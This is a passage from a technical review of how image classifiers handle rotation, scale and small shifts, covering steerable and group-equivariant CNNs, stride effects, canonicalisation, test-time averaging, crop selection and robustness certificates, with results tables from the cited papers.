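Weiler, Hamprecht and Storath (2017), in *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs*, use a larger set, the circular harmonics

ψ(r, φ) = τ(r)·e^(ikφ),

where r is the distance from the centre, τ fixes how the weights vary with distance, and k is the number of waves around the circle. Rotating such a filter by θ multiplies it by e^(−ikθ). The network learns how much of each harmonic to include, and the layer turns the finished filter by adjusting those multipliers. On rotated MNIST, the error fell as the number of orientations grew and levelled off at about 12 to 16. With 16 orientations it was 0.88%, or 0.71% when the training digits also received random extra rotations.

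Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, brought these designs under one condition on the filter k:

k(gx) = ρ_out(g)·k(x)·ρ_in(g⁻¹).

Here g is a rotation or reflection, and the matrices ρ describe how the input and output channels mix when g transforms the image. For Cohen and Welling's network, ρ moves the four maps one place along the cycle. Weiler and Cesa compared 57 models with about the same number of weights. The table gives the errors of those that differ only in the number of orientations.

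| Orientations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on rotated MNIST (%) | 2.48 | 1.32 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Error on upright MNIST (%) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Covering every rotation angle did not reduce error further. *Harmonic Networks* (2016) restricts each filter to circular harmonics so that its features rotate predictably at any angle. Weiler and Cesa's versions had error rates of about 1.5% on rotated MNIST, compared with 1.01% for their best network for continuous rotation. Requiring features to rotate predictably at every angle leaves the network fewer filters to choose from.

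### Filters at several sizes

The construction for scale applies one filter at several sizes. In continuous form, the response at position p and filter size s is

y(p, s) = (1/s²)·∫ x(q)·w((q − p)/s) dq.

If the image grows by a factor r, the new response at position p and size s equals the old response at position p/r and size s/r. Responses therefore move outwards in the image and along the list of sizes, as a rotation moves them around the cycle of orientations.

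Unlike rotation angles, sizes do not form a cycle. Suppose a layer has filters of sizes 1, 2 and 4, and the image doubles in width. The old response at size 1 now appears at size 2, but the old response at size 4 would need a filter of size 8, which the layer lacks, so the maximum over sizes can change. Shrinking an image also destroys detail that no filter can recover, so scale equivariance is at best approximate on real images.

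Resizing a small filter by interpolation causes the same artefacts as rotating one. *Scale Steerable Filters for Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) therefore builds the resized versions from a fixed set of basic filters. Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders (2019), in *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks*, built a full network this way. They reported the best results at the time on MNIST digits of varying size and on STL-10, a small set of 96-pixel photographs. Neither test shows how much such a network would reduce the large drop in a ResNet's accuracy on shrunken ImageNet photographs.

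### Where exact rotation equivariance fails

On a square pixel grid, only quarter turns and reflections move every pixel onto another pixel. Rotating by any other angle requires interpolation somewhere, even with steerable filters. In *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions*, Kundu and Kondor (2025) show that the resulting error for a transformation g is at most Δ(g) times the sum of the absolute pixel values, where Δ(g) depends only on the interpolation method and is zero when g maps the grid onto itself. Small filters are affected most because their inner ring has too few pixels to represent many harmonics. Weiler and Cesa left out harmonics that were too fine for the grid, and widened their filters from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 when they used eight orientations.

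A second problem is that rotating an image leaves empty corners, which a network can use as a clue. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) removed this clue in *Using and Abusing Equivariance* by blacking out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, in both training and testing.

Strides can break even the guarantee for quarter turns. For example, max pooling with a width of 2 and a stride of 2 reduces the row 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 to 9, 1, because the windows cover only the first four values. Turned by 180 degrees, the row becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, 9, and pooling gives 1, 1. The 9 is lost because pooling always leaves out the last value in the row.

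For an input of width i, a window of width k and a stride of s, nothing is left over if

(i − k) mod s = 0.

Edixhoven and colleagues proved that a network is exactly equivariant to quarter turns only if every layer meets this condition. *Deep Rotation Equivariant Network* (2017) had already given an equivalent rule, but many networks violated it. For example, *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports that its ResNet-44 for CIFAR-10 is only approximately equivariant.

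A standard ResNet-50 breaks the rule at all five strided steps when the image is 224 pixels wide. Increasing the width to 225 pixels satisfies the rule at every step and also makes the zero padding even.

To test whether a network can exploit the fault, Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small one to distinguish an image from a copy rotated by 90 degrees. The network had a single group convolution with a stride of 2, followed by pooling over positions and orientations, so in theory it could not succeed. It distinguished the two perfectly with a 32-pixel image but could not tell them apart with a 33-pixel image.

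Choosing the right image size restores equivariance to quarter turns but not to translation. In *Group Equivariant Subsampling*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2021) designed subsampling layers that are equivariant to translation and rotation. They tested these layers in networks that compress and reconstruct images, and the compressed features generalised well to unseen positions and orientations.

### Accuracy on sideways images

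Edixhoven and colleagues also measured how the fault affects performance. They trained ResNets on ordinary images, without adding rotated copies, and tested them on images rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The exact and approximate versions had the same quarter-turn design and differed only in input size. The PatchCamelyon dataset consists of microscope images of tissue, which have no natural upright position.

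| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary, as photographed | Ordinary, mean of four turns | Approximate, as photographed | Approximate, mean of four turns | Exact, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70.00 | 48.10 | 72.48 | 60.01 | 72.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | 93.20 | 52.68 | 94.80 | 79.19 | 93.41 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-44 | 70.09 | 38.62 | 75.00 | 58.82 | 72.28 |
| PatchCamelyon, ResNet-44 | 85.35 | 82.43 | 87.52 | 86.66 | 87.40 |

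The exact network lost no accuracy on sideways and upside-down photographs. The means include the upright images, so they understate the other networks' losses. On the three rotated versions of ImageNet alone, mean accuracy is about 41% for the ordinary network and 56% for the approximate one.

This is the strongest direct evidence that changing the architecture can protect a ResNet against rotation. But it covers only the four rotations built into the network, and the ImageNet figures are not based on repeated runs. For angles in between, the evidence comes from MNIST, where the exact network, trained on upright digits, did better on rotated ones than the approximate networks, which did better than the ordinary one.

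On tissue images the differences are much smaller. The training images already show tissue in every orientation, so the ordinary network learns most of what is built into the others. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) introduced a quarter-turn version of DenseNet for this kind of image. In Edixhoven and colleagues' test, the exact ResNet gained two points on unrotated tissue and five over the four turns.

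### ConvNeXt with built-in quarter turns

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, asked in November 2026 when rotation equivariance helps a modern convolutional network. They rebuilt ConvNeXt-Small as ConvNeXt-C4, where C4 is the mathematical name for the four quarter turns. Both networks have the same depth and the same total number of channels, but ConvNeXt-C4 divides its channels into four orientations. Each block works in two steps. It first applies a 7 by 7 filter to each channel, turned to match the channel's orientation. It then mixes the orientations with weights that depend only on the difference between them:

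y(r) = Σ W((r′ − r) mod 4)·x(r′), summed over r′ = 0, 1, 2, 3.

Sharing weights in this way reduces the number of parameters from 50.3 million to 8.4 million.

The network ends with four lists of 192 numbers, one per orientation. In the "equivariant" version, the classifier receives all four in order, so it can still use the image's orientation. In the "invariant" version, it receives a summary that stays the same when the lists are reordered.

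Hölzl and colleagues trained networks three times on each of nine datasets, which range from 3,300 to 262,000 images. The table gives accuracy on unrotated images, averaged over classes. The last two columns are for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Accuracy (%) | ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt, trained on quarter turns | C4, invariant | C4, equivariant | ConvNeXt, pretrained | C4 equivariant, pretrained |
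|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 56.13 | 47.03 | 63.78 | 71.35 | 95.68 | 94.32 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 29.13 | 16.03 | 48.60 | 57.00 | 86.30 | 82.20 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 35.79 | 25.05 | 27.72 | 38.53 | 66.99 | 62.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.07 | 60.79 | 73.51 | 75.67 | 70.03 | 62.49 |
| PatchCamelyon | 83.18 | 82.47 | 84.43 | 85.02 | 90.37 | 90.01 |
| Mean of all nine | 57.26 | 49.55 | 62.55 | 67.52 | 84.47 | 81.63 |

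Without pretraining, the equivariant version won on every dataset, by 10.3 points on average. The advantage shrank as the number of training images N grew. The best-fitting line was

gain in points = 52.74 − 9.72·log₁₀(N),

which reaches zero at about 267,000 images. The slope depends heavily on the aircraft dataset, and without it the gain falls by 6.2 points per tenfold increase in data instead of 9.7. Pretraining reversed the result, leaving ConvNeXt-C4 2.8 points behind.

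A similar comparison between two vision transformers gave an average gain of 10.5 points without pretraining. The gain on aircraft was 2.6 points, compared with 27.9 for ConvNeXt, so the gain depends on more than the amount of data.

Part of the gain may reflect how poorly a 50-million-parameter network learns from a few thousand images. With a much smaller ConvNeXt, the advantage of equivariance fell from 11.8 points to 4.8. Hölzl and colleagues take this as a hint that larger equivariant networks might gain even more, but overfitting in the large ordinary network could also explain the difference.

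Datasets with more rotational symmetry did not benefit more from equivariance. Hölzl and colleagues measured symmetry by training a classifier to tell original images from randomly rotated ones, which is harder when the dataset is more symmetric. The classifier was most accurate on aircraft, where equivariance helped most, and did barely better than chance on PatchCamelyon, where the gain was 1.8 points. But PatchCamelyon is also the largest dataset, which could explain its small gain. Nine datasets are too few to separate the effects of symmetry and size well.

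They also tested the networks on shifted data without retraining. ConvNeXt-C4 led by 15.3 points when trained on Oxford Pets and tested on another collection of dog photographs. It led by 2.3 points on tissue images prepared at other hospitals and by 1.5 on a second collection of scenes. After ImageNet training, it trailed by 4.5 points on ImageNet-V2. These differences are close to those on the original datasets, which suggests that ConvNeXt-C4 classified better where data was scarce but did not tolerate the shift any better. None of the four test sets isolates a geometric change.

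In the only direct check on rotation, the equivariant ConvNeXt kept 69% of its predicted labels under quarter turns, hardly more than the ordinary ConvNeXt's 66%. The ordinary network kept 90% when it was trained on quarter turns. Equivariant layers pass orientation to the classifier in a predictable form, so a classifier that uses orientation will still change its predictions when the image is turned. Only the invariant version guarantees the same label after a turn.

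### Losing orientation as a clue

Invariance discards information that may help identify an image. A fully rotation-invariant network confuses 6s with 9s and has trouble telling some handwritten 2s from 5s. Orientation is also a clue in photographs. On the SUN397 scene dataset, the invariant ConvNeXt-C4 scored 8.1 points below the ordinary network, while the equivariant version scored 2.7 points above it.

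Hölzl and colleagues tested how much their classifiers relied on orientation by replacing the four sets of classifier weights with their average. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points without pretraining and by 4.9 with it. These figures probably overstate how much orientation helps, because the classifiers were not retrained after the change. Training a separate invariant version avoids that problem. Without pretraining, this version was 5.0 points less accurate than the equivariant one.

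One compromise, partial equivariance, is to make the early layers equivariant to rotation and relax the requirement in later ones. Weiler and Cesa did this because edges and textures occur at every angle even in upright photographs. On upright MNIST, a network with 16 orientations throughout had an error of 0.95%. Dropping the requirement after the fifth layer lowered the error to 0.75%, below the 0.82% of a comparable network without rotation equivariance. On STL-10, a wide ResNet with eight orientations in its first block, four in the second and only mirroring in the third cut the error from 12.7% to 9.8%. These gains were measured on upright images, and partial equivariance guarantees nothing about the network's output on rotated ones.

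Ill-fitting strides, often chosen by accident, make a network only approximately equivariant, which has a similar effect. Edixhoven and colleagues' approximate networks beat the exact ones by 2.7 points on unrotated CIFAR-100 images but trailed them by 13.5 points over the four turns. During ImageNet training, the equivariance error in the last stage rose above its starting value, so the network had learned to exploit the inexact equivariance. Edixhoven and colleagues report the same tendency on PatchCamelyon, where orientation should carry no information, and suggest the network may have been exploiting an unknown bias in the data.

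### Computing cost and the case for augmentation

A layer with 16 orientations produces 16 response maps for every filter. Weiler and colleagues point out that it takes about as much computation as an ordinary layer with the same total number of maps. A network of such layers is therefore slower than an ordinary network with the same number of parameters, but it needs fewer parameters to produce the same number of maps. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) describes a layer that needs less computation because it shares one spatial filter across orientations. On rotated MNIST, this layer had a lower error than ordinary group convolution with a similar number of parameters.

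A network that needs fewer operations is not always faster. ConvNeXt-C4 needs 37% fewer operations than ConvNeXt, but its first implementation processed 1,089 images per second, compared with 2,321 for ConvNeXt. After Hölzl and colleagues rearranged the data in memory and tuned the software, both networks processed about 2,410. They used nearly the same amount of memory in training, at 19.9 and 20.2 gigabytes.

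Data augmentation needs no new layers and can cover any transformation that a program can apply, including changes of viewpoint, for which group convolution on flat images has no counterpart. However, it tends to lower performance on upright images. The ordinary ConvNeXt lost 7.7 points on them when trained on quarter turns and 2.0 when trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees.

The gap between building in rotation and training on rotated images is smaller on a larger dataset. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compares the two approaches on ImageNet-100, a 100-class part of ImageNet, using non-convolutional networks. When trained with random rotations of up to 180 degrees, the ordinary network scored between 85.0% and 86.5% at the four quarter turns, and its upright accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.5%. The equivariant network scored between 88.4% and 88.6% whether or not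 it trained on rotated images. It was more accurate than the rotation-trained ordinary network on both upright and rotated images, but by only two to four points.

Augmentation and steerable filters also work together. Weiler and colleagues trained networks on upright digits and tested them at all angles. Adding random rotations to the training data greatly reduced the ordinary network's average error but raised its error on nearly upright digits. The network with 16 steerable orientations generalised well without augmentation, and augmentation did not raise its error on nearly upright digits. Adding quarter turns made no difference because the network already treated all four orientations alike. Finer rotations did help, probably by keeping the filters from fitting the pixel grid too closely.

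## Correcting images and predictions at test time

Group convolution and data augmentation both require training a new network. An alternative is to keep an existing classifier and either correct its input, for example by turning a sideways photograph upright, or combine its predictions for several transformed copies of the image. These corrections also introduce errors. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs at eight orientations from 49.0% to 62.4% but lowered its accuracy on upright photographs from 73.3% to 64.4%.

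### Spatial transformers

The idea of correcting the image first became popular with the spatial transformer, a module that Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Spatial Transformer Networks*. It trains together with the classifier and has three parts:

1. A small localisation network takes the image and outputs the six constants of an affine transformation.
2. A grid generator uses those constants to find, for each pixel of the corrected image, the matching position (x, y) in the original.
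3. A sampler computes the value at that position from the surrounding pixels.

With U(m, n) as the original pixel values, the sampler computes

V = Σ U(m, n)·max(0, 1 − |x − m|)·max(0, 1 − |y − n|).

At most four pixels have a weight above zero. In a single row, if the pixels at positions 3 and 4 have values 10 and 30, sampling at 3.25 gives 0.75·10 + 0.25·30 = 15. Sampling at 3.35 gives 17, so the value rises by 20 per pixel moved right. During training, this rate of change shows which way to move each sampling point to reduce the classification error, and therefore how to adjust the localisation network. This requires only class labels, so nobody has to record how each training image was rotated.

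| Test | Error without spatial transformer (%) | Error with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotated | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| MNIST, rotated, resized and moved | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| MNIST, moved among clutter | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| House numbers, 64-pixel crops | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| House numbers, 128-pixel crops | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 200 species of birds | 17.7 | 15.9 |

The module helped most where the object filled little of the frame. On bird images, the best network used four transformers and images twice as wide as those the original network used. With two transformers and images of the original size, the error was 16.9%, so some of the gain may come from finer detail. In all these tests, the training images varied in the same ways as the test images, so the results show that the module helps a network learn such variation but do not measure robustness to a geometric shift.

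The localisation network is an ordinary network, so its design does not guarantee that its output rotates with the image, and its estimate can be wrong at angles that were rare in training. Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg (2020) point this out in *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance*. They also describe a problem with transformers that act on feature maps deeper in the network, which Jaderberg and colleagues also used. If one channel responds to the letter W and another to M, an upside-down W activates the M channel. Rotating the feature maps back moves the response to the right place but leaves it in the wrong channel. Enlargement causes a different failure, because a filter of fixed size no longer covers the whole object. Only translation avoids both problems. *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition*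 (2020) gives a fuller proof.

In experiments on digits, house numbers and plankton, Finnveden and colleagues found that spatial transformers acting on feature maps compensated less well for rotation and scaling than those acting on the input image. Their remedy lets the localisation network use the classifier's early layers but applies the transformation to the original image.

### Canonicalisation

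Canonicalisation gives the guarantee that spatial transformers lack, by requiring the pose estimate to turn with the image. Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022) set out the general method in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*. Let h(x) be the estimated pose of image x, written as a transformation, and let f be any classifier. The corrected classifier is F(x) = f(h(x)⁻¹x). If h(gx) = g·h(x) for every allowed transformation g, then

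h(gx)⁻¹gx = (g·h(x))⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹g⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹x,
so F(gx) = F(x).

For example, if the estimated rotation is 20 degrees for an image and 110 degrees after a quarter turn, undoing it produces the same picture both times. Even if the estimate is always 90 degrees too large, the classifier still receives the same picture each time, but lying on its side.

Kaba and colleagues describe two ways to build h. One is a small group-convolution network that gives each orientation a score, so that rotating the image shifts the scores cyclically. The other uses an "energy" E, a function that should be low for images in the standard pose, and chooses the g that minimises E(g⁻¹x). An image and its rotated copy have the same set of candidates g⁻¹x, so the same candidate minimises E for both unless there is a tie. E can therefore be any function.

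They tested both on rotated MNIST:

| Method | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 4.90 |
| Ordinary network, extra random rotations in training | 3.30 |
| Group convolution, 4 orientations | 2.28 |
| Canonicalisation, random untrained estimator | 3.91 |
| Canonicalisation, energy | 3.35 |
| Canonicalisation, 4 orientations | 2.41 |
| Canonicalisation, 64 orientations | 1.99 |

Even an untrained estimator helped, because the poses it outputs, though arbitrary, still rotate with the digit. The energy version did worse than the trained estimators because its search for the minimum energy got stuck in flat regions.

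### Pretrained networks

A network pretrained on upright photographs needs its input in a familiar pose, not just a consistent one. In *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) found that training on the classification error alone does not produce familiar poses. On CIFAR-10, the orientations the estimator chose were spread evenly around the circle. So they added a penalty, −log p(0°), where p(0°) is the probability that the estimator gives to leaving a training image as it is. The penalty relies on the training photographs being upright.

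The table shows accuracy for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 after further training on three datasets. "Rotated" is the average over eight orientations 45 degrees apart, including upright.

| Further training | CIFAR-10, upright (%) | CIFAR-10, rotated (%) | CIFAR-100, upright (%) | CIFAR-100, rotated (%) | STL-10, upright (%) | STL-10, rotated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0 | 57.8 | 85.8 | 44.9 | 98.3 | 73.9 |
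| On images at the eight orientations | 95.8 | 94.4 | 83.0 | 79.7 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| With canonicalisation, no penalty | 93.3 | 93.0 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| With canonicalisation and penalty | 96.2 | 95.3 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 97.0 | 96.4 |

Augmentation with the same eight rotations gives most of the same gain over ordinary training. Canonicalisation adds 2.4 points on rotated CIFAR-100 images but only 0.1 on rotated STL-10 images, and it lowers the score on upright STL-10 images by 1.3 points.

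The case for canonicalisation is stronger when retraining the main network would take too much compute. Mondal and colleagues left SAM, a segmentation model with 641 million parameters, unchanged and trained only the pose estimator. This estimator added 0.3% to the number of parameters and 7.3% to the running time, and made SAM's score the same at all four quarter turns. But a poor estimator can lower the score on upright images. The score of Mask R-CNN, another segmentation model, fell from 45.6 to 35.8 with a small estimator and to 44.5 with a larger one.

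*Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) removes the need for group convolution in the estimator. Its method passes every rotated copy of the image through an ordinary network and chooses the pose by comparing each output with a fixed reference vector.

### Correction without any training

Singhal and colleagues computed the energy with models already trained on very large numbers of photographs. One part comes from CLIP and is low when the image clearly resembles some category. The other comes from the image generator Stable Diffusion and is low when the image looks typical. For the ImageNet tests, they used only the CLIP part and tried eight rotations of each image.

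| ImageNet accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, upright | ResNet-50, rotated | ViT, upright | ViT, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.3 | 49.0 | 79.4 | 58.8 |
| Estimator from Mondal and colleagues, trained on other data | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.7 | 60.5 |
| Singhal and colleagues | 64.4 | 62.4 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Correction with the true angle | 73.3 | 70.8 | 79.4 | 77.4 |

The bottom row separates two sources of error. Rotating a photograph and then rotating it back lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.5 points because the image blurs and loses its corners. Choosing the wrong angle lowers it by another 8.4 points, from 70.8% to 62.4%. By these figures, correcting every image raises ResNet-50's overall accuracy only if more than about 40% of the images arrive at a random orientation.

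The same approach can handle changes in viewpoint. Singhal and colleagues used TRELLIS, a program that builds a 3D model from one picture, to render the object from 60 directions, and classified the view with the lowest energy. On rendered objects, accuracy from the hardest viewpoint rose from 12.0% to 62.0%. On difficult frames from real videos, it rose from 5.7% to 49.5%, but classifying a randomly rotated copy of the frame gave 38.8%. The researchers had selected frames on which the classifier gave the true label a low probability, so almost any change was likely to help. The full correction took 13.3 seconds per image.

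In June 2026, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*. They tested about twenty energies, all existing scores for detecting images unlike the training data, and nine methods of minimizing them. The choice of energy mattered greatly. On SI-Score images with rotated objects, an unmodified ResNet-50 scored 48.0%. Using an energy based on its class scores gave 48.3%, while using the distance to the most similar training features gave 60.7%.

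To protect upright images, Lindner and colleagues add two conditions. The program searches for a better pose only if the image's energy is above a threshold, and it keeps the result only if the energy has fallen. On handwritten characters and 3D point clouds, the conditions preserved most of the accuracy on untransformed inputs but reduced the gain on transformed ones, because some of those fell below the threshold and were not corrected.

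Training on transformed images, where possible, still works much better. On rotated, sheared and resized handwritten characters from the EMNIST dataset, Lindner and colleagues' method without the threshold scored 56.1%, compared with 82.1% for a network trained with augmentation. Other recent work covers more kinds of transformation. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025), for example, applies canonicalisation to local changes of scale.

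### When the estimated pose jumps

A small change in the image can cause a large change in the estimated pose. Suppose a program tries rotations in steps of 45 degrees and picks the one that leaves the object closest to upright. It doesn't rotate an object tilted by 22 degrees, but it rotates one tilted by 23 degrees by 45 degrees, leaving it tilted 22 degrees the other way. A one-degree difference in tilt therefore changes the classifier's input by 44 degrees. Kaba and colleagues list this lack of smoothness as a limitation of their method.

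Finer steps would shrink this jump, but some jumps are unavoidable. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that no continuous choice of pose exists for sets of points under rotation and reflection if there are more points than dimensions. The simplest case is two points on a line, at positions a and b, where mirroring turns (a, b) into (−a, −b). A canonicalization rule must map both pairs to the same one of the two. As the pair moves gradually from (1, 0) through (0, 1) to (−1, 0), a rule that never jumps and leaves (1, 0) unchanged must leave every pair on the way unchanged, including (−1, 0). But (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are mirror images and should have the same canonical form, so the rule must jump somewhere.

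The argument also applies to an image and its copy rotated by 180°. Any image is the sum of a part that this rotation leaves unchanged and a part that it negates. The second part takes the place of (a, b) in the argument.

The prediction can remain continuous even when the chosen pose jumps. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) guarantees this by using the classifier itself to choose the transformation. The guarantee holds because the highest of several continuous scores is continuous, even where the highest-scoring pose changes.

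### Averaging over transformed copies

Averaging avoids choosing a pose. For a set G of transformations, the averaged prediction is

F(x) = (1/|G|)·Σ f(gx), summed over g in G.

If G contains the four quarter turns, rotating x by 90 degrees only reorders the terms, so F is exactly invariant. The table gives a classifier's probability of "dog" for two photographs of dogs, with "cat" as the only other class.

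| Photograph | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° | Average | Averaged label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | Dog |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | Cat |

For the first photograph, averaging corrects the labels at the two orientations that the classifier gets wrong on its own. For the second, averaging makes the label wrong at every orientation, including upright.

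Canonicalisation avoids this problem when it finds the right pose, because it then uses only the prediction for that pose. In the SI-Score test, averaging over 16 rotations gave ResNet-50 an accuracy of 54.9%, about halfway between no correction and the best canonicalisation. Singhal and colleagues compared the two methods for CLIP at eight orientations. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised accuracy from 65.4% to 82.8% and canonicalisation raised it to 93.7%. On STL-10, where CLIP was already robust, averaging raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.6% and canonicalisation raised it to 97.5%.

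Averaging over N copies requires running the classifier N times. Canonicalisation with a small trained estimator requires running it only once, plus the estimate. Singhal and colleagues' method has to score every copy, so with eight rotations and only the CLIP energy, it takes about as much computation as averaging. With five steps of Stable Diffusion per copy, they put it at about 56 times the computation of a single prediction.

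The two methods also work better together than alone. In the 3D viewpoint test, choosing the single best view gave a mean accuracy of 79.5%, and averaging over ten random views gave 76.4%. Averaging over the ten views with the lowest energy gave 84.5%.

### Realistic one-pixel translations

Shifman and Weiss also choose the input consistently, but for small camera movements. They tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays fully visible in every crop. To detect changes in a network's internal representation, they searched 1,300 photographs of the same class for the one with the most similar features, then checked whether the search returned the same photograph after the crop moved. "Worst" in the table means the most damaging of the eight one-pixel shifts.

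| Network | Nearest photograph changes, random shift (%) | Nearest photograph changes, worst shift (%) | Label changes, worst shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.0 | 53.7 | 13.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 13.7 | 34.4 | 5.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 18.0 | 43.0 | 14.6 |
| DINOv2 | 15.2 | 37.6 | 6.6 |
| AFC | 3.5 | 10.2 | 2.7 |

In 2024, Shifman and Weiss tested OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, both leading models at the time. In both, a one-pixel shift could change the nearest photograph for about 40% of images. For AFC, whose guarantee covers wrap-around translation, the share was about 10% (the paper's summary gives 11%).

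This test is strict because several of the 1,300 photographs of one class may be almost equally similar, so a slight change in the features can alter which ranks first. Labels were far more stable, but DINOv2's probability for the correct class sometimes varied widely as the crop moved by a few pixels. Shifman and Weiss attribute the regular rise and fall to the vision transformer's non-overlapping patches, which act like a large stride.

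### Choosing a crop by its content

Their remedy, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, works with any trained classifier:

1. Take every k by k crop of the n by n image and compute a score from its pixels.
2. Discard crops at the edge of the range and crops that do not score higher than all eight of their neighbours.
3. Classify the remaining crop with the highest score.

The score can work without locating the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers, adds up the products and keeps the remainder after division by a constant. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to bright or dark blobs. When the camera moves slightly, most of the same crops are still available, so the same one is usually chosen. Adaptive polyphase sampling chooses its grid by a similar rule.

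The guarantee follows from counting crops. With n = 224 and k = 140, a crop can start at 224 − 140 + 1 = 85 positions along each axis. The original image and its eight one-pixel shifts together contain crops from 87 by 87 positions, and 83 by 83 of those positions are available in all nine images. If the highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere, it falls on a shared crop with probability

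(83/87)² ≈ 91%,

and all nine images then give the classifier exactly the same input. For shifts of up to Δ pixels, the bound is

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ)/(n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

At nine pixels it is only 42%. These are lower limits, since a good classifier often gives the same label to two different crops.

The next table compares each network before and after crop selection, using the scoring rule that gave the higher accuracy.

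| Network | Accuracy (%) | Nearest photograph unchanged, worst one-pixel shift (%) | Label unchanged, worst shift of up to nine pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 → 73.3 | 59.2 → 93.5 | 75.2 → 82.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 → 78.9 | 65.6 → 95.0 | 85.7 → 87.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 → 67.8 | 57.0 → 95.2 | 65.3 → 83.8 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 → 82.7 | 62.4 → 94.7 | 84.2 → 89.9 |

The claimed drop of about one point in accuracy roughly holds for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, but the ConvNeXts lost four to five points. A 140-pixel crop covers only 39% of the image's area, and some networks evidently lose less accuracy than others when the rest is missing. At nine pixels, ConvNeXt-L's labels became only 1.7 points more stable. Shifman and Weiss did not report results for a ResNet with crop selection.

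One proposed alternative is to choose 224-pixel crops from 256-pixel images, which should not reduce accuracy because standard testing uses crops of that size. But this would leave only 33 positions per axis and lower the one-pixel bound to (31/35)², or 78%.

Crop selection also handles wrap-around translation. If crops may wrap around the edges, every translated image contains the same set of crops, so consistency is 100%. DINOv2 kept an accuracy of 83.9%. The method covers only whole-pixel translations.

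### Certificates for a range of transformations

The crop-selection bound describes the average over many images and does not identify which images are safe. A certificate is a proof for one image that no transformation in a stated range changes its label. Testing many angles cannot prove this, because it can miss an angle that changes the label.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a system called DeepG that bounds the value of every pixel over the whole range. For rotation, it proceeds as follows:

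1. Compute the pixel's value at a sample of angles.
2. Fit one straight line just below these values and another just above them.
3. Calculate how far the true value could cross each line between the samples, and move the lines outwards by that amount.
4. Carry the bounds through the network layer by layer. The label is certified if the correct class must always score higher than every other class.

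The bounds become looser with each layer, so DeepG may fail to prove that a network is robust even when it is. Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes more computation.

Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, certify a vote over random copies of the image instead of a single prediction. Suppose the copies are translated by random distances from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and one label wins with probability p above one half. Moving the original image only moves the centre of that bell curve, provided that successive translations add up exactly, as they do with wrap-around. No translation shorter than

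σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can then change the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 10 pixels and p = 0.9, the certified distance is 12.8 pixels. In practice TSS estimates p from a finite number of copies, so its certificates hold with high probability, not with certainty.

Rotating an image twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle, because each rotation involves interpolation. TSS therefore certifies predictions at closely spaced angles against pixel changes up to a set size, then proves that the image at any angle in between differs from a certified one by less than that. It certified correct labels for 30.4% of ImageNet test images under rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

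Certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while a search gives an upper bound. When Engstrom and colleagues searched the same range for the worst rotation, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 45.0% accuracy. This figure and the certified one are for different classifiers, so neither classifier's true worst-case accuracy necessarily lies between them.
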